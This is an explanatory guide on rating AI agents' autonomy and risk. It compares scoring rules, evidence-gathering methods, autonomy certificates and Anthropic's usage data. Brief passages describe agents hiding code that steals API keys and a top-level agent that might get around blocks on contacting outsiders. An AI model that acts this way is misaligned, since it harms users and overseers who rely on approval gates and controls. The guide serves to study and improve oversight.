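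Multiplying impact by autonomy makes sense if human review prevents harm, because more autonomy then adds the most risk where a mistake would be worst. But the two scores overlap. An impact score of 10 describes an agent that can write directly to a trading system *without human confirmation*. Adding an approval step could lower both scores, so the formula might count that one step twice.

### Letting the worst score decide

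Liu and colleagues designed ARC so that good scores can't offset bad ones. An assessor scores each of ARC's twelve factors from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) and separately assigns an autonomy level from L1 to L5. An agent is in Tier 3, the highest risk tier, if any factor scores 3 or the agent is L5. Otherwise, any score of 2 puts it in Tier 2. If every factor scores 1, the agent is in Tier 1, although an autonomy level of L3 or L4 can move a borderline case up to Tier 2.

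ARC also averages the twelve scores and treats an average of 1.5 or more as medium risk, but this doesn't affect the tier. The average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one factor scores above 1, and a single such score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3.

A less autonomous agent can therefore end up in a higher risk tier. In Liu and colleagues' illustrative ratings, decision-support systems are only at autonomy level L1 or L2 but are in risk Tier 3, because some handle regulated medical or financial data. Agents that make purchases and payments are at L3 but in Tier 2.

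The weakness of this rule is that a single disputed score can decide the tier. Liu and colleagues give the purchasing agent a 1 for action authority, a score their definitions reserve for read-only or advisory agents. Full authority to carry out transactions should score 3. If the purchasing agent has that authority, correcting the score moves it to Tier 3.

The rule also makes it hard for an agent to be in the lowest tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues rate, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find ARC too restrictive, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is reasonable for a safety check, but it makes the tiers less useful for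 choosing between products. For example, C would be in Tier 3 because it is L5, and H probably would be too, because its user's files and mail contain sensitive data.

### H and C under four rules

To see the effect of each rule more easily, suppose a rater scores H and C on just three factors, persistence, reach and unreviewed action, each from 0 to 4. H gets 4 for persistence and 4 for reach, but 1 for unreviewed action because it has two approval gates. C gets 1 for persistence and 2 for reach, but 4 for unreviewed action because it has no gates.

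| Rule | H | C | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | H |
| Product | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 | H |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Unreviewed action alone | 1 | 4 | C |

These scores are debatable. H can overwrite files and install programs without asking, so a stricter rater might give it 2 or 3 for unreviewed action. C would still have the highest score on that factor, and H would lead by more on the sum and the product.

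Adding the scores without weights is still a judgment about how much each factor matters, because it treats a point on one factor as equal to a point on any other. H is two points ahead of C on reach and three ahead on persistence, so its total is higher even though it is three points behind on unreviewed action. If unreviewed action counted double, C would lead 11 to 10.

When a rater multiplies the scores, an extra point raises the total by a larger proportion if the starting score is low. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the total, while going from 3 to 4 adds only a third. A geometric mean with equal weights is the cube root of this product, so it ranks agents in the same order. Multiplying suits factors that cause harm only in combination. An agent with no reach can't do much damage however long it runs, so a total of 0 seems fair. But if a rater decided that C had no persistence, its total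 would also fall to 0, even though it could still buy ten kettles in one task.

If the level is the maximum of the factor scores, a low score on one factor can't offset a high score on another. This is useful when one extreme property is reason enough for concern, but it gives the same level to an agent that scores 4 on one factor and an agent that scores 4 on all of them. Using only the unreviewed action score ignores the other two factors. That might suit someone who wants to know which agent is more likely to spend money before they have seen the order, but not someone worried about an attacker reading their mail.

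### Why adding ordinal scores needs a reason

The scores from 0 to 4 are ordinal, like autonomy levels, but adding them treats every step as the same size. Suppose the rater numbers the steps of unreviewed action 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, because paying without review seems far worse than anything below it. The order is the same, but C now has 11 points and H has 9. The ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either numbering.

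Multiplication has the same problem, and its result also depends on where the numbering starts. Narayanan and Nagaraj number their degrees of autonomy from 1 to 5. Numbering them from 0 to 4 would keep the order, and 0 arguably suits an agent that needs approval for every action. If the tier boundaries stayed at the same percentages of the maximum, 4 of the 17 simulated agents would drop a tier. One of them, an agent that reports on capital, would leave the tier with the strictest testing without having changed at all.

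The maximum doesn't depend on the size of the steps, but it still requires scores to be comparable across factors. Tying H and C at 4 assumes that the worst reach is as serious as the worst unreviewed action.

Evidence could justify adding the factor scores together. For example, if each point on any factor added about £50 a year to a user's expected losses, a total of nine would mean £450 and a total of seven would mean £350, so the totals would be worth comparing. *How Agenticness Works* offers no such evidence for its equal weights. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that they chose the cap on tools for their simulation and that a real institution would need to calibrate it against operational data. Chojecki has a better basis for his calculations because many of his scores start as measurements, such as a count of uninterrupted actions, though he still has to choose the weights and baselines.

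Some comparisons need no such justification, because if one agent scores at least as high as another on every factor, the sum, product and maximum will never rank it lower. An agent with 4, 4 and 2, for example, can't rank below H under any of them. But H scores higher than C on two factors and lower on the third, so any ranking of the two involves a judgement about which factors matter more.

### What happens at the cut-offs

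Dividing a total into levels discards more information. Suppose a rater adds up the three scores and labels any agent with at least 9 points "high". H has exactly 9, so if its user blocked its access to a few folders and its reach fell from 4 to 3, it would lose the label, although it would behave almost as before. An agent with 1 for persistence and 4 each for reach and unreviewed action would also have 9 points. It could delete files and send emails without asking, which H can't do, yet both would be labeled "high".

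The same thing happens with more elaborate formulas. Narayanan and Nagaraj's capital-reporting agent has 29.0 points and is in Tier 1. An agent with 28.4 points would be in Tier 2 with the collateral agent, which has 15.8, even though its score is much closer to the capital-reporting agent's. The tier also affects how much testing an agent gets, because Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 samples of an agent's reasoning in Tier 1 but only 200 in Tier 2.

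Any cut-off will have agents close to it on both sides. Showing the total beside the level at least lets readers see which agents are near a cut-off. But two agents with the same total can still differ completely, and readers need the factor scores to see how.

### When a single total is useful

Someone looking through hundreds of tools can't study eight factor scores for each one, and a rough ranking by total score may be enough to produce a shortlist. *Developers*, the technical guide to the agenticness directory, describes how to sort tools by score or set a minimum. A minimum helps someone who wants a tool that can act, but it is a poor way to find a safe one, because a low score can mean that a tool does very little or that it does a lot with weak safeguards.

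A total can also be used to select agents for closer review. It doesn't have to measure risk precisely, as long as it catches the agents that need attention and the extra checks are practical. Narayanan and Nagaraj's Tier 1 agents must pass tests against prompt injection before they run, while Tier 3 agents need only a check of their outputs. ARC similarly requires documentation and audit logs in its lowest tier, and outside validation and continuous monitoring in its highest. The maximum is often the best rule for this purpose, because missing a dangerous agent usually does more harm than reviewing a safe one.

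A published formula is also easier to challenge than an overall impression. The directory's owner could trace Devin's low score to missing evidence about how it recovers from errors. The owner also invites companies to document features the evaluation missed. Liu and colleagues advise reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, and with a fixed method evaluators can see which score changed.

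The total can offer these advantages without being the only result. The directory also lists hosting and a simple autonomy category as separate fields, so a user can sort by score and then rule out tools that are fully autonomous or run only in the cloud. To choose between H and C, a user would also need to look at the scores for reach and unreviewed action, because H's two-point lead doesn't show that only C pays without asking.

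## Gather the evidence and assign the level

Marketing pages were poor evidence for Devin's agenticness score. A rater can get better evidence by reading the full public documentation, inspecting the agent's code, or testing the agent with a user present. Each method can miss something that another would catch.

### Reading the public documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* applies the documentary method to 30 agents. Its researchers, led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, recorded 45 fields of information about each one as of 31 December 2025. The fields cover the product, the company, the technical design, autonomy and control, interaction with websites and other software, and safety.

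The researchers used AI models to find 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to reach at least L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. It also had to be a general-purpose public product that was either popular or from a major developer. The results are therefore weak evidence about small or specialised agents.

Seven of the researchers annotated the agents. Each covered certain categories of fields across all the agents, to keep the entries consistent. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 fields by discussion. They also had an AI model, GPT-5.2, use web search to look for errors in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand. They opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but ran no experiments. Even for open-source agents, they read the documentation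 and not the code.

In December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23 per cent of the companies responded, and the team received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Most entries therefore depend on what developers had already published.

The researchers sorted the agents into three groups. The table gives the usual range of levels in each group and the number of safety fields for which they found no public information.

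| Group | Agents | Usual autonomy levels | Safety fields without information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 in operation | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Each agent has eight safety fields: guardrails, sandboxing (confining the agent to an isolated environment), the types of risk evaluated, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark results, bug bounties and known incidents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute because it leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

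The ranking of the groups is not entirely stable. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the project's results in February 2026, reported that browser agents had the most missing safety information, at 64 per cent, just ahead of enterprise agents at 63. The revised paper reverses that order. There are only five browser agents, so a single field changes the group's figure by 2.5 percentage points. Chat agents clearly have the least missing information in both versions.

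These figures count publications, not injuries or losses, so they don't show that more autonomous agents are less safe. A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long report about a dangerous product. The difference between groups may also come from who makes the agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report on safety more fully than most developers, and according to the AI Agent Index, they make seven of the twelve chat agents but only one of the five browser agents.

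Counting the safety fields that contain information can be misleading, because an agent can apparently look less transparent when nobody has reported a problem with it. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and its field for known incidents records the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry has information in the other seven fields but "None found" under incidents.

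Relying on documents can also lead a rater to assign the wrong level. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry rates that agent L5 because the annotator had seen no way for the user to take part after assigning the task. But the entry states that the user can pause the agent at any time, which is more control than the definition of L5 allows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes Perplexity's Comet as offering no means of user involvement during a task, but Comet stopped to ask a Consumer Reports reporter for his contact details. Perplexity may have changed the product between the two assessments, or its documents may not mention such requests.

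### Inspecting the code

A rater with access to an agent's code can look for approval gates directly. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, using applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy, mostly by checking settings in the code.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
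|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Isolated, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of interactions between agents | No set end to the interactions |
| Human in the loop | Consults the user at every step | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs |

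For example, AutoGen has a setting called "human_input_mode". "ALWAYS" scores as lower autonomy, "TERMINATE" as middle and "NEVER" as higher.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight got the highest for actions. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default that runs code in an isolated container.

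The researchers agreed fairly well. Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The figures come from ten applications, so they are only a first indication that raters can tell from code whether an agent consults its user more reliably than they can tell what it is able to do.

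Cihon and colleagues also use "autonomy" more broadly than Feng and colleagues do. Their scores for actions and environment describe an agent's reach. A rater who wants a level from L1 to L5 should keep those two scores separate from the level and base it mainly on the scores for human involvement and orchestration.

A setting can still be misleading. With "ALWAYS", an AutoGen agent asks for input after every step, but if the developer has given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay even if the user hasn't answered. An application can also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work unsupervised. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy preliminary check, but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. An inspector might find an approval request in the code but not be able to tell whether it appears once a day or at every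 mouse click.

Most buyers can't use this method, because most agents' code isn't public. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 23 are fully closed source. If H's developer published its code, an inspector could examine it and would need to check whether the approval gate for deletions also covers the command line. If the gate covers only H's "delete file" tool, H could erase a folder by running a command, and its description would be wrong. C's code is on its provider's servers, so an inspector would need the provider's cooperation.

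### Testing with a user on hand

Feng and colleagues propose a test that they call an assisted evaluation. The agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, who can be a person or another AI agent, stands by and records any help they give. The rater first chooses a threshold, T, such as completing 80 per cent of the tasks. The test then proceeds in rounds:

1. The user gives no help. If the agent reaches T, it is L5.
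2. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its proposals, as at L4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and feedback, as at L3.
4. The user keeps increasing their involvement until the agent reaches T, and the rater assigns a level from the record of that round.

An L1 rating takes five rounds. To save time, the rater can start at the level they expect, then reduce the user's involvement if the agent passes or increase it if the agent fails. Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure but report no results from it, so the numbers below are invented.

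Suppose H attempts 50 office tasks, 20 of which involve sending or deleting something. Its user can send it advice as it works. T is 80 per cent, or 40 tasks. The rater tests H as it is, then with a better model, and finally with both approval gates switched off while keeping the better model.

| Help from the user | H | H with a better model | Better model, no gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 (54%) | 29 (58%) | 43 (86%) |
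| Approvals | 36 (72%) | 43 (86%) | Not needed |
| Approvals and advice | 42 (84%) | Not needed | Not needed |
| Level | L3 | L4 | L5 |

Without a user to approve its actions, H can't complete more than 30 tasks while its gates are on, so it can't be L5. Removing the gates raises its rating from L4 to L5, as should happen if the test measures designed autonomy. But switching to the better model had already raised the rating from L3 to L4, even though H still asked for approval of the same actions. The test therefore measures a mixture of H's design and the help it needs to do the work well.

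The level also depends on the threshold, T. With T at 70 per cent, the original H would be L4. With T at 90 per cent, even advice wouldn't be enough, and the user would have to take over some of the work. Like a higher threshold, harder tasks would lower the level.

A more serious problem is that C may never get a level, even though it is L5 by design. Suppose it completes 30 of 50 shopping tasks, or 60 per cent, which is below T. It never asks for help and its user can't send it messages, so extra rounds can't improve the result. C would also pay without asking in the tasks it gets wrong, so failing them isn't a sign of low autonomy.

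The difficulty arises because Feng and colleagues treat two aims as one. They want to measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, as Lassiter and Bent also recommend, but their procedure finds the minimum involvement the agent *needs* to pass. C needs help that it never requests, and another agent might request approval for work it could have done alone.

A simpler test would fit the design definition better. The rater runs the agent once, as its user will receive it, answers every request and offers no other help. The rater also tries to pause the agent, send it a message and take over. The rater then assigns the level based on the agent's requests and the controls available, and reports the completion rate separately. H would be L4 and C would be L5, regardless of how many tasks they failed. The full assisted evaluation would still help an employer estimate how much staff time an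 agent will need.

A buyer can run a small version of this test at home with a harmless task, such as having the agent email them. But no test covers every situation. C might stop when a shop sends a security code, for example, and a rater would miss this if none of the test shops sent one.

### Why one product can have several levels

The AI Agent Index rates ChatGPT Agent from L2 to L4 because the user can take control and hand it back (L2), and the agent can ask for feedback (L3) but in some cases carries on if none comes (L4). An ordinary ChatGPT chat is L1, while the "deep research" feature is L3 to L5. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* warns that people who use one chat window for everything may not anticipate which requests will lead to actions with real consequences.

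Settings also affect the level. By default, Claude Code can read files but must ask before it edits them or runs commands. In plan mode it works much like a simple chatbot, but in auto-approve mode it can take many steps without asking. A published rating should make clear whether it describes the default level, which new users will get, or the highest level they can reach by changing the settings.

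Enterprise agents are harder to rate because building an agent and running it are separate activities. HubSpot's Breeze lets a company's staff create agents by filling in templates, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rates this building stage L1 to L3. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval, so the finished agent can be L5.

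The person who builds such an agent may be careful and closely involved, while a colleague whose records it changes never hears from it. For that colleague, only the agent's level of autonomy while running matters. The Index rated the most capable agent that customers could easily set up on each platform, so a particular company's agent may be less autonomous than the published level indicates.

Updating an agent or moving it to a different setting can also change its level. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new occasions for the agent to seek approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard might create new tasks for it to divide with its user.

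### Recording the level and rating again

A level applies to a particular configuration of the agent, so the rater needs to record that configuration:

1. Note the product, its version, the AI model and the date. If a cloud service has no version number, the date has to serve instead.
2. Note the mode and every setting that affects approvals, and mark any that differ from the defaults.
3. List the agent's tools and what each can read, change, send or spend. Include where the agent runs and which accounts it can use.
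4. Note which actions need approval, and whether one approval also covers later actions.
5. Try or look up each way for the user to step in, such as sending a message, pausing the agent, taking over or shutting it down.
6. Name the scale, assign the level and keep the evidence. Save copies of web pages, because developers edit them.

The rater should check the level again if anything in the first five steps changes. A new model, tool or approval setting requires retesting, but a change to the wording of a menu doesn't. The rater can usually repeat only the tests that the change could affect. Cloud providers can change an agent without any action by the user, so a rating also needs a date for its next routine check.

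An agent can change a lot without changing level. Suppose H's user switches off approval for sending email but keeps it for deletions. H is still L4, because its user still approves some actions, but it can now email anyone in the address book before its user has seen the message. H would also remain L4 if an update gave it a payment tool that didn't require approval. Both changes would appear in the record, though not in the level. If the user switched off approval for deletions as well as email, H would become L5, unless the user could still send it advice or take over while it worked.

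### Autonomy certificates

Buyers can't easily do all this themselves, so Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body do it and issue a digital document called an autonomy certificate. The certificate would give the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

To obtain a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company could act as certifier. A change to the agent's specifications or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer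 renewed it, though renewal could be quicker for minor updates.

It would be hard to prove that an agent with adjustable settings goes "no higher" than its certified level. A developer couldn't honestly certify Claude Code at L1 on the basis of its plan mode, because the user can switch to auto-approve. The certificate would have to state the highest level the settings allow or apply only to a version with locked settings.

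The proposal also does not specify how much testing each level requires. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents at higher levels. This is a design rule, not a finding, but it makes sense where a person is less likely to catch an error before it takes effect.

No independent body appears to issue autonomy certificates yet. The nearest equivalent is a scheme that the consulting firm Accenture is developing for agents in its own gallery. Accenture's *Agent Maturity* page shows a sample certificate that gives an investment research agent level L3, a security grade of A and an expiry date one year after issue. An AI model assigns the level by answering a yes-or-no questionnaire from the agent's metadata, without observing the agent at work.

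Accenture cites Feng and colleagues as an inspiration and borrows their names for the user's roles, but changes what some levels mean. Its L3 involves several agents that coordinate, which Feng and colleagues don't require. At its L4, the user mainly approves or rejects the agent's plan, whereas Feng and colleagues' L4 agent displays its plan without seeking feedback.

Companies can already get a different kind of certificate for their agents, under the AIUC-1 standard. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (CPA Practice Advisor, May 2026) reported that the audit firm Schellman had certified the agents of Fieldguide, which makes software for accountants. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page describes a similar service that combines an audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor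 and so has an interest in promoting the standard, says auditors must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs.

That is much of the evidence an autonomy rating needs, but these firms describe a certificate for security, safety and reliability and do not mention an autonomy level. An L2 agent and an L5 agent could presumably both pass. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the standard is new and has not yet established its credibility.

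*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal, adapts the kind of digital certificate that websites use so that it can record an agent's owner, capabilities, trust level and limits on delegation. The trust level is not an autonomy level, because a company might trust an agent for asking before every payment.

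## Check whether a higher level means more risk

A user might need to know about risk when deciding whether to switch off an agent's approval requests, or when choosing between two products with different autonomy levels. Switching off approval requests changes only the agent's autonomy, while its model, tools and accounts stay the same. Two products also differ in almost every other way. More autonomy can make each product riskier even if the one with the higher level is still the safer of the two, so evidence that settles one decision may not settle the other.

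Both decisions need a measure of risk. Lassiter and Bent give one from Rabanser and colleagues, which multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the result. Autonomy mainly affects how many harmful actions take effect, while reach mainly affects how severe they are.

### The argument that risk grows with autonomy

Four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) that risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent. They accept semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, but find no clear benefit in fully autonomous ones.

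The scale has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and the values to run it with. At the fourth, it also decides whether to keep going. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They identified 14 values that these sources promote or that agents put at risk, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. They judge that nine face more risk at higher levels, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, they expect both new risks and new benefits.

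One of their reasons is that errors accumulate. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step and nobody checks its work, it has about an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps. A wrong choice early on can also spoil everything after it. A second reason is that actions that look safe separately can be harmful together, and a person who doesn't see them can't notice the danger. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people had to compare separate warning systems to establish that the alarm was false.

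The argument is plausible, but it relies on reasoning from published descriptions rather than counts of harm. It also doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of better tools. At the third level, an agent runs tools that a developer chose, while at the fifth it can run any code it can write, which lets it do much more. Mitchell and colleagues explain that developers can block an agent's contact with outsiders at the first four levels because they control which code it can use. An agent at the top level might get around the block. That is a good reason to fear the top level, but it doesn't show how much of the danger would remain if the tools stayed the same.

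The order of H and C is reversed on this scale. H can write a program and run it from the command line, so it probably belongs at the top, although its two approval gates leave its user some control. C only operates a browser, so it fits the fourth level. A buyer who used the levels from Feng and colleagues to apply the warning about high autonomy from Mitchell and colleagues would therefore pick the wrong agent.

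Other guides combine autonomy with reach in the same way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks, has a design rule that "autonomy raises failure severity". But its lowest-level agents only read evidence, while higher-level agents can propose changes and then make them. Failures may become more severe simply because the agent can change the network. The paper also notes that strong gates make an error less likely to become an executed action, an effect that does come from limiting autonomy.

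A user who has to approve an agent's actions will stop some harmful ones and miss others. If the user switches approvals off and the agent otherwise behaves the same, all of them take effect, so the harm can't fall and will usually rise. Anthropic also says, in its discussion of trustworthy agents, that less oversight leaves an agent more room to misread what its user wants.

Even this argument has exceptions. A user who doesn't understand the work may reject good actions, and waiting for an answer can cost money. If a thief is emptying a user's bank account while the user is asleep, an agent that can freeze the card immediately protects the user better than one that asks first. People may also watch an agent more closely when they know it won't ask for approval. But anyone who wants to remove an approval gate on these grounds should be able to say which exception applies.

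### When one approval makes little difference

Feng and colleagues cite the paper by Mitchell and colleagues among the warnings about autonomy, but they doubt that levels cleanly separate safe agents from dangerous ones. Their counterexample is the pair of revenue-earning agents from the first section, which differ only in that the L4 agent needs a simple approval and the L5 agent doesn't. They use it to challenge corporate safety frameworks, including the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that treat a model as more dangerous once it can complete certain tasks autonomously. The L4 agent would pass such a test because it can't finish without approval.

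How much the risk differs between the L4 and L5 agents depends on what the L4 agent's user approves. Suppose each agent takes on 100 paid jobs, and 5 of them would cause harm. If the L4 agent asks for approval only once, before it starts, its user doesn't know about the harmful jobs, and approving lets all 5 through. If it asks before each job, the user might catch 3 of the 5. Both designs fit L4, but the first has the same risk as the L5 agent, and the second has less than half that risk.

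The counterexample therefore shows that moving up a level can add almost no risk. It doesn't show that this is usually the case, and Feng and colleagues don't claim that it is. They warn that attackers have more ways into an agent as its autonomy increases, and that an L4 agent may store its user's passwords. They disagree with Mitchell and colleagues mostly about whether the level is precise enough to measure the risk.

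Feng and colleagues' advice on where to use each level also complicates comparisons between products. They recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and L4 for jobs with many small decisions, where a wrong one does little damage. If developers follow that advice, agents with higher ratings will do less dangerous work. A survey of the market could then find that these agents cause less harm, even if every one of them would be safer with more supervision. Similarly, streets with speed bumps may have more accidents than streets without them, because councils put speed bumps where drivers were already crashing.

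In ARC's illustrative ratings, too, some less autonomous agents are in higher risk tiers than more autonomous ones. For example, Liu and colleagues put a hypothetical L3 agent that calls outside services in the highest tier because of the systems it can reach and the ways data can leave. Evidence from real use would be more persuasive than judgements about imagined agents.

### What Anthropic found in real use

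*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) is the largest study of autonomy and risk in use. Part of it covers Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its Claude models. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means that it appears to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each. They published these ten as examples of high risk or high autonomy:

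| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Testing security by gaining extra privileges and stealing credentials | 8.3 | 3.3 |
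| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email for urgent business messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |

More autonomous work is not always riskier. The agents that monitor computer systems have one of the highest autonomy scores and the lowest risk score. They run without anyone directing them, but a missed check or a false alarm usually does little damage. The agents that retrieve medical records mostly follow instructions, yet a single mistake could show a patient's history to the wrong person.

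Most of the activity on the API was low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Agents with autonomy scores of 3 to 4 made restaurant reservations or small changes to code. Those with scores above 6 sorted customer service requests or entered models in data science competitions. Only a few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy.

About 80 per cent of the tool calls in the sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

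Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. It appeared in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may also bring harder tasks. All these figures for human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, but rarely missed involvement that was there.

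### How far the scores can be trusted

Claude produced the scores. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. They relied on Claude's general judgement and gave it no strict criteria for each number, so they recommend using the scores to compare actions rather than interpreting any one score by itself. A gap like that between 8.0 and 3.2 probably reflects a real difference, but one between 7.5 and 7.7 probably doesn't.

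Each score applies to a single tool call. The researchers couldn't link API calls into whole sessions, so they couldn't see whether an agent's small error at step 3 grew into a large one by step 30. Mitchell and colleagues expect this kind of growing error to be one of the main ways autonomy does harm. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample.

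Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. They omit clusters with too few tool calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by a handful of people would not appear.

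The risk score also differs from risk to the user. It rates how bad the consequences could be without counting how often things went wrong, so it is closer to severity alone than to severity combined with likelihood. It also includes harm to anyone, not just the user. A mistake with medical records, for example, mainly harms patients, who may not know that an agent was involved. Cryptocurrency trading scores only 2.2, less than giving out fire safety information, though someone whose savings were in the trading account would probably rate it much higher.

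### Why the ten clusters can't give a correlation

Across the ten clusters in the table, the correlation coefficient between risk and autonomy is about −0.47. The coefficient runs from −1 (one always falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Taken at face value, −0.47 would suggest that more autonomous work tends to be less risky.

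That result comes from how Anthropic chose the examples. Every cluster is in the table because its risk or its autonomy is high, so work that is low on both can't appear. Restaurant reservations and small code changes are missing, for example, although Anthropic found plenty of low-risk activity of that kind. If risk and autonomy rose together, many clusters would be low on both, and the selection would remove them. Among the clusters that remain, a low score on one measure always comes with a high score on the other, which lowers the coefficient.

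The figure also depends heavily on one row, the cluster of agents that hide code to steal keys, which may well be a security test. Without that row, the figure changes from −0.47 to about −0.86, so it is weak evidence about nearly a million tool calls.

Anthropic's post plots all the clusters that were large enough to include, but gives no correlation coefficient for them. Even a correlation across every cluster would only describe which kinds of work people hand over to autonomous agents. You couldn't use it to predict how the risk would change if the agent that retrieves medical records began sending them out without waiting for requests.

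### What users do as they gain experience

The other part of Anthropic's study covers its coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions the researchers could follow in full. This part is more relevant to the decision about switching off approvals, because the same people can use Claude Code with approvals on or off.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

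Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

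The figures could have other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input, and that beginners see more approval requests because these are on by default. An automatically approved turn may also contain more actions than one that stops for permission, which gives users more to interrupt. People who had a bad experience may have left before their 750th session, which would make those who remain look more trusting than users in general. None of the figures measure harm, so we can't tell from them whether experienced users lost more or less work after turning on automatic approval.

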